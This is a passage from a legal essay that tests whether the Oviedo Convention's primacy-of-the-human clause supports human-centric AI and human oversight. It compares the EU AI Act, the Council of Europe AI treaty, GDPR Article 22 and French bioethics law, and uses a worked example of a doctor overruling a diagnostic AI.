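In the section on health, Mantelero keeps Article 2's priority for the human being's interests and welfare, but has them prevail over the performance and efficiency of AI systems instead of "the sole interest of society or science". This is a fair application of the clause when efficiency is a social interest, as when a public hospital uses AI to treat more patients with the same staff. It is harder to justify when the efficiency only increases a company's profits, which Article 2 does not mention.

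Mantelero also omits "sole", which makes his rule stricter than the original. A system that shortens the queue for everyone, including the patient it assesses, does not serve society alone. He justifies the principle by citing geopolitical and economic competition over AI, which is a reason to want such a rule in a new treaty but not evidence that Article 2 already contains one.

The data protection version is further from the clause. Mantelero acknowledges that the data protection treaties do not state the primacy principle, but considers it implicit in them. He relies partly on a 2019 Council of Europe recommendation on health data, which says that data processing should serve the person whose data it is. He also cites a commentary on UNESCO's bioethics declaration that bases the primacy of the human being over science on respect for dignity. His other source is Recommendation 2102, which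 adds little because the Assembly was quoting Article 2.

From these sources Mantelero concludes that AI must "serve mankind". But Article 2 protects the individual, often against the interests of everybody else. Suppose a company trains a diagnostic system on patients' records without their permission, and the system saves many lives. The company could plausibly claim to serve mankind, although it has put the patients' interests second. It would still violate Mantelero's formula, which also requires full respect for human rights, but the patients' protection would come from their right to privacy rather than from the phrase about serving mankind.

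Mantelero traces human control to a separate origin, data protection law, which began with the idea that people should control information about themselves. The preamble to Convention 108+ bases personal autonomy partly on that control. Mantelero extends it to control over what AI systems do with the information. Like Le Déaut, he takes the word "meaningful" from the debate on autonomous weapons. He also wants to protect the freedom of human decision-makers, such as doctors or judges, to disregard an AI system's recommendation.

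In his paper for the Council's committee, Mantelero lists human control and oversight among the issues that biomedical law leaves unresolved. His example is AI used for diagnosis, where he worries about biased data and opaque processing, and he proposes borrowing guidance from data protection. This proposal suggests he did not think Article 2 already required a person to oversee such systems.

In the chapter, Mantelero groups primacy with human control because both concern the relationship between people and technology, and the committee's paper lists both among the few principles common to the fields he studied. This is the best support in his work for citing them together. But a legislator looking for the legal source of human oversight would have to turn to Convention 108+, as Mantelero does.

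He also draws on other parts of the Oviedo Convention, several of which need less rewriting to apply to AI. Article 3 requires equitable access to health care, and he extends it to the benefits of AI. He proposes expert committees to assess AI, modelled on the ethics committees that review medical research. Article 28, which the ministers had also chosen in 2017, requires public discussion of the fundamental questions raised by biology and medicine, and only the subject has to change for it to cover AI.

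### The AI treaty

In its December 2020 feasibility study, the Council's committee proposed human dignity as the first of its principles for AI, with no separate principle of primacy. The Oviedo Convention remained more prominent in health care. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt used it as a framework in a 2021 report on AI and the doctor–patient relationship for the Council's biomedicine committee. One of his concerns was that doctors might give less weight to patients' own accounts of their well-being when they have measurements from an AI system. The primacy clause fits this problem well because hospitals may adopt such systems to benefit society, and patients may be worse off as a result.

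The Assembly's legal affairs committee, which had put Article 2 into the 2017 recommendation, welcomed the final draft of the AI Framework Convention in April 2024 (Ævarsdóttir, 2024, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention that May. Hernández Ramos, in *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention*, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

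The preamble of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence names the European Convention on Human Rights, the European Social Charter and Convention 108, among others, but omits the Oviedo Convention. Article 7 requires states to respect human dignity and individual autonomy in activities involving AI. Unlike Article 2 of the Oviedo Convention, it does not rank the individual above society or science, so it more closely resembles Article 1 of that convention.

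The negotiators may have left out the Oviedo Convention partly because they wanted countries outside the Council of Europe to join the new treaty. Hernández Ramos writes that they designed it as a universal framework open to such countries. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024, and none is a party to the Oviedo Convention. But this cannot fully explain the omission, because the preamble also names the European Convention on Human Rights, which the United States cannot join. The negotiators may also have regarded the Oviedo Convention as a treaty about medicine.

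The AI Framework Convention takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A state can join it without accepting the Oviedo Convention, so it can take on duties about dignity and autonomy in AI without being bound by the primacy clause.

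## Whether the clause supports human-centric AI and human oversight

People who cite the primacy clause in debates about AI may mean any of three rankings. Article 2 itself puts the individual above the sole interest of society or science. Some readers read it as putting humans above machines, so that no machine could count for as much as a person. Others read it as putting human decisions above automated ones, so that a person can always overrule a computer.

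One of these rankings can hold without the others. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. It does this without anyone's approval, because the patient could die before a doctor decided. The patient's welfare comes first, even though a machine makes the decision. Surgeons had been implanting defibrillators since 1980, and the Oviedo Convention did not end the practice. A ministry that uses no computers can still force people into dangerous experiments. Humans then make the decisions, but the individual's welfare does not come first. An owner who can scrap a machine at will ranks above it, but may still let it make decisions that harm other people.

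### What the European Union means by the terms

The European Commission appointed 52 experts in 2018 to write ethics guidelines for AI. In the final version, published in April 2019, they described a "human-centric approach" in which the human being enjoys a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy" in civil, political, economic and social life. In philosophy, moral status means how much a being matters for its own sake, so the phrase comes closer than Article 2 to ranking humans above machines, although the experts did not specify what humans have primacy over.

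*Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, had a similar phrase without the word "moral". On the next page, the group wrote that the Oviedo Convention had made it "unambiguously clear" that fundamental rights are the foundation for the "primacy of the human being" when technology changes. This is the best evidence that the clause influenced the idea of human-centric AI, since it shows that the people who defined the term for the European Union had read the clause.

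But they cited the Convention as a precedent for the method of deriving ethical principles from fundamental rights. They attributed the human being's special status to the EU's own treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The corresponding chapter of the final guidelines also omits the reference to Oviedo. Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that commenters accused the draft of confusing ethics with law, and that a small legal task force revised it to remove the confusion. The task force may have deleted the reference because the passage used a treaty to justify ethical principles, but this is a guess.

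COMECE, a commission of Catholic bishops, took part in the same consultation. Its *EU Guidelines promote a Human-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that it reaffirmed "the primacy of the human person" in its comments on people and robots. Catholic teaching has its own source for that idea. In *Laborem Exercens*, his 1981 encyclical on work, Pope John Paul II asserted "the primacy of man over things", by which he meant the means of production, however modern. The encyclical ranks humans above machines more clearly than Article 2 does.

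The 2019 guidelines distinguish three forms of human oversight. In the first, a person can intervene in every decision a system makes, which the experts considered often neither possible nor desirable. In the second, a person takes part in the design and monitors the system in operation. In the third, a person keeps the power to decide when and whether to use the system. The guidelines therefore support human control over AI systems without requiring a human decision in each case.

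The EU's AI Act of 2024 turned some of this into law. Its recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties, describe AI as "a tool for people" whose ultimate aim is to increase human well-being. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems that people can effectively oversee. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system. In *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard*, the international lawyer Amoroso (2026) points out that the article's stated goal is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article treats oversight as a safeguard and does not assume that human judgment is better.

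Article 14 does not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that a reform of the EU's medical device rules could remove medical devices from the AI Act altogether. The association has an interest in the matter because its members test and certify products.

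### From Article 2 to human control

An argument that derives human oversight from the primacy clause needs four steps:

1. The interests and welfare of the individual prevail over the sole interest of society or science.
2. People develop and use AI in the interest of society or science.
3. AI must therefore serve the individual.
4. AI can serve the individual only if humans control it.

The argument assumes only that people use AI for purposes that can conflict with someone's interests, so it does not depend on the standing of machines. If a machine ever had interests, Article 2 would not rank them, and the expert who connected "primacy" with other species in 1993 did so to oppose the word.

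The individual's priority is law only in biology and medicine, and only in states that have ratified the Convention. A defender can reply that the principle is also a more basic moral one, and that if a hospital may not sacrifice a patient to science, a bank has even less excuse for sacrificing a customer to a credit model. That is plausible for the bank, but the rule was made for people who entrust their bodies to professionals with a duty of care, and it does not fit every relationship. A tax office that uses AI to detect fraud rightly puts society's interest above an individual's interest in not paying. Outside medicine, the principle would need its own list of exceptions, like the one Article 26 provides for medicine.

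The premise about society and science is also doubtful, because companies develop much of today's AI for profit, which Article 2 does not mention. One could reply that if even the public good cannot override a patient's welfare, a company's earnings certainly cannot. This is a good argument and fills the largest gap in the clause's wording, but it is an inference from Article 2 that a court that reads treaties closely might not draw.

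In the earlier example, a company trains a diagnostic model on patients' records without their permission, this time with records supplied by a hospital. The patients' health does not suffer, and some of them may later benefit from the model. On a narrow reading of "sole", the clause does not apply, since the project does not serve science or society alone. The hospital has ignored the patients' choice, and the better objection comes from Article 10, which protects private life in relation to health information. Human oversight would not help the patients either, because they would have had no say in the model's training even if a doctor checked every diagnosis it made.

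The EU's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space is a compromise. Researchers and companies will be able to obtain permits to train algorithms on health records without asking each patient. Patients may opt out, but their individual choices will not determine whether the research happens.

Even if the first two premises hold, they do not establish that AI must *serve* the individual. Article 2 settles conflicts between the individual's interests and those of society or science, but it does not require every activity to benefit a particular person. The Convention even permits some research that does not benefit its participants. Similarly, an AI system that forecasts the weather or proves theorems may serve no identifiable person's welfare without harming anyone's. A defender could argue instead that AI must not sacrifice the individual. The clause supports this weaker conclusion,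 at least in medicine, but the AI Act goes further and describes AI as a tool whose purpose is to increase human well-being.

Article 2 also does not rank one human being above another, so it does not require an AI system to serve its user at other people's expense. If a user asks a system how to make a flu virus spread more easily, a rule that AI must serve the person instructing it would require the system to help. Article 2 would not, because the people the virus might kill are human beings too. Ranking human decisions above automated ones handles this case worse than Article 2 does, because it would favour the user's request over the system's automated refusal.

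A defender of the rule that humans should decide would answer that the system's developer decided in advance which requests it should refuse, so one human decision prevails over another. That is true, but the rule does not determine whether the user's or the developer's decision should prevail. The reason to prefer the developer's decision here is the safety of everyone else, and that reason would still apply if the system had worked out for itself that it should refuse.

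### When the doctor overrules the machine

The step from AI serving people to people controlling AI is the weakest, because human control may make people worse off. In a hypothetical example, a thousand patients are scanned for a disease. A doctor alone would misdiagnose 100 of them, and an AI system alone would misdiagnose 50. The hospital lets the doctor see the system's answer and overrule it.

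| Who decides | Wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| The doctor alone | 100 |
| The AI system alone | 50 |
| The doctor overrules the system for 60 patients and is right about 20 | 70 |
| The doctor overrules the system for 25 patients and is right about 20 | 35 |

Each correct overruling removes an error and each mistaken one adds one. In the third row, the doctor corrects 20 of the system's 50 errors but introduces 40 new ones, which leaves 70. The power to overrule therefore reduces errors only if the doctor is right more than half the time when using it. This count treats all errors as equally bad. If missing the disease is much worse than a false alarm, a doctor who overrules the system only in order to request another test could do good even if most of those decisions were mistaken.

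If the third row describes the hospital, its patients' welfare is a reason to remove the doctor's veto. Article 2 puts that welfare first, so in this case it counts against human control of individual diagnoses. Some patients may still prefer a doctor's judgment, and the clause protects their interests as well as their welfare. Others may want the machine's answer, and for them the doctor's veto can conflict with both their health and their wishes.

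A possible reply draws on Amoroso's case for human oversight. He accepts that people make mistakes, often bad ones, but argues that AI systems fail differently because they detect statistical patterns without understanding what they mean. Someone who doubts this account of AI can still accept the practical point, which requires only that people and machines make different mistakes. The 20 patients whom the doctor rescues in both of the last two rows are examples. But the doctor has to recognise which patients they are, and the difference between 70 errors and 35 depends entirely on that skill.

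Overseers can also fail by trusting a computer's output too readily. Article 14 requires that they be able to remain aware of this tendency, known as automation bias. A doctor who approved everything would leave the number of errors at 50.

A stronger reason for human control is that the system's error rate may change. A new scanner or a different group of patients could double it, and the hospital would not know unless somebody compared the system's diagnoses with what later happened to the patients. This is a good reason to monitor the system and to be able to withdraw it, but it does not justify a human veto over every scan. Article 2 can support this kind of oversight in medicine only if there is evidence that it protects patients. Under the same clause, a hospital should abandon a form of oversight that harmed patients.

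### Older sources of human oversight

The dates also count against the claim that human oversight descends from the primacy clause, because France had a rule on automated decisions 19 years before the Oviedo Convention. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, known as Safari, to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. The scandal led to the data protection act of January 1978. Its first article required computing to serve every citizen and not to harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties. Under the second article, no administrative or private decision that involved assessing human behaviour could be based solely on an automated profile, and judges could not base such an assessment on an automated profile at all.

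The act thus both stated that technology serves people and limited automated decisions, which is what writers on AI hope to find in Article 2. It is a better precedent than Article 2 for both because it was about computers and applied to employers and banks as well as hospitals.

Convention 108 of 1981 gave people rights to see and correct their data but had no rule on automated decisions until its modernisation in 2018. The EU adopted such a rule earlier, in its 1995 data protection directive, whose recitals also state that data-processing systems "are designed to serve man". Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit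 consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" creates a difficulty, as "sole" does in Article 2, because an organisation might add a token human to escape the rule. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case by holding that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

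In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning human oversight take cues from the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR gives the person affected a right, which they can give up by consenting, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act imposes a duty on manufacturers that no patient or customer can waive. Part of that duty probably comes from industrial safety. The EU's 1989 machinery directive already required emergency stop devices on most machines, and Article 14 mentions a "stop" button.

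The best case for a link with bioethics is the French *garantie humaine*, or "human guarantee". In 2018, as France prepared to revise its bioethics law, the national ethics committee proposed guaranteeing human supervision of every use of digital technology in health care. It also proposed giving anyone who wanted it access to a person who could explain their care. This resembles the right to human contact that the Parliamentary Assembly had recommended a year earlier. France had ratified the Oviedo Convention in 2011, so Article 2 was part of the law the committee was working with.

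The revised law of 2021 requires less. A health professional who uses a medical device based on machine learning must inform the patient and, where appropriate, pass on the resulting interpretation, while the device's designers must make its operation explainable to users. The law does not explicitly require a doctor to make the final decision. Its duties are closer to the Convention's rules on informed consent than to the primacy clause. Advocates of the *garantie humaine* have also proposed that panels of doctors and patients review samples of a system's results, which would suit the hospital in the example better than a veto over each scan.

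### How human oversight left the AI treaty

Amoroso's account of the AI Framework Convention negotiations suggests that European states did not believe the primacy clause already required human oversight. If they had, they might have been expected to defend it, but they did not. The 2020 feasibility study listed human control and oversight among the essential principles that existing law did not explicitly secure, so it evidently did not count Article 2 as securing them.

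The first draft of the treaty, in June 2022, contained a right to human review of AI decisions that affect people's rights. It also gave people the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human being. The right to review was gone from the draft of July 2023, and the option of human contact was gone by December. A mention of the "importance" of human review stayed in brackets until it was removed in the last round of negotiations. In April 2024, the Assembly unanimously asked for human review to be restored, without success.

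The negotiators met behind closed doors, so the reasons for the deletion are uncertain. Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement, and that the Council's members conceded to attract signatures from outside Europe. If so, the deletion reflects a political bargain and is weak evidence of how European governments understood Article 2. Either way, the treaty's text leaves out human oversight.

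Article 8 of the treaty requires "oversight", which Amoroso warns against confusing with human oversight. In its commentary on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) describes oversight as the mechanisms for monitoring and guiding AI activities, such as audits, certification and supervisory authorities. Human oversight is narrower and means that a person can review or overrule a particular output. A state could satisfy Article 8 by setting up a good AI regulator, even if a computer rejected benefit claims with nobody checking them. The Council encourages states to include human oversight among these mechanisms and links it to "human determination and human agency". This link connects human oversight with Article 7, on dignity and autonomy, which the Council describes as part of "human-centric regulation".

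The Council also mentions human oversight in its commentary on Article 15, which requires "effective procedural guarantees" when AI significantly affects human rights. It writes that these guarantees "should, for instance, include" such oversight. Amoroso infers from "should" that oversight is the preferred way to comply but not compulsory. The commentary, like the one on the Oviedo Convention, is not an authoritative interpretation.

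Amoroso nevertheless thinks that states may have to require human oversight, for a reason outside the treaty's text. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that states must not only refrain from violating rights but also regulate dangerous activities to minimise foreseeable risks. Courts have applied this duty mainly to industrial and environmental hazards. Amoroso extends it to AI systems that make or inform decisions about people's rights. His argument has two advantages over one based on Article 2. It applies outside medicine, and individuals can take a state to the Court for breaching the duty. But it depends on oversight reducing the risk, so a government could challenge it with figures like those in the third row of the table.
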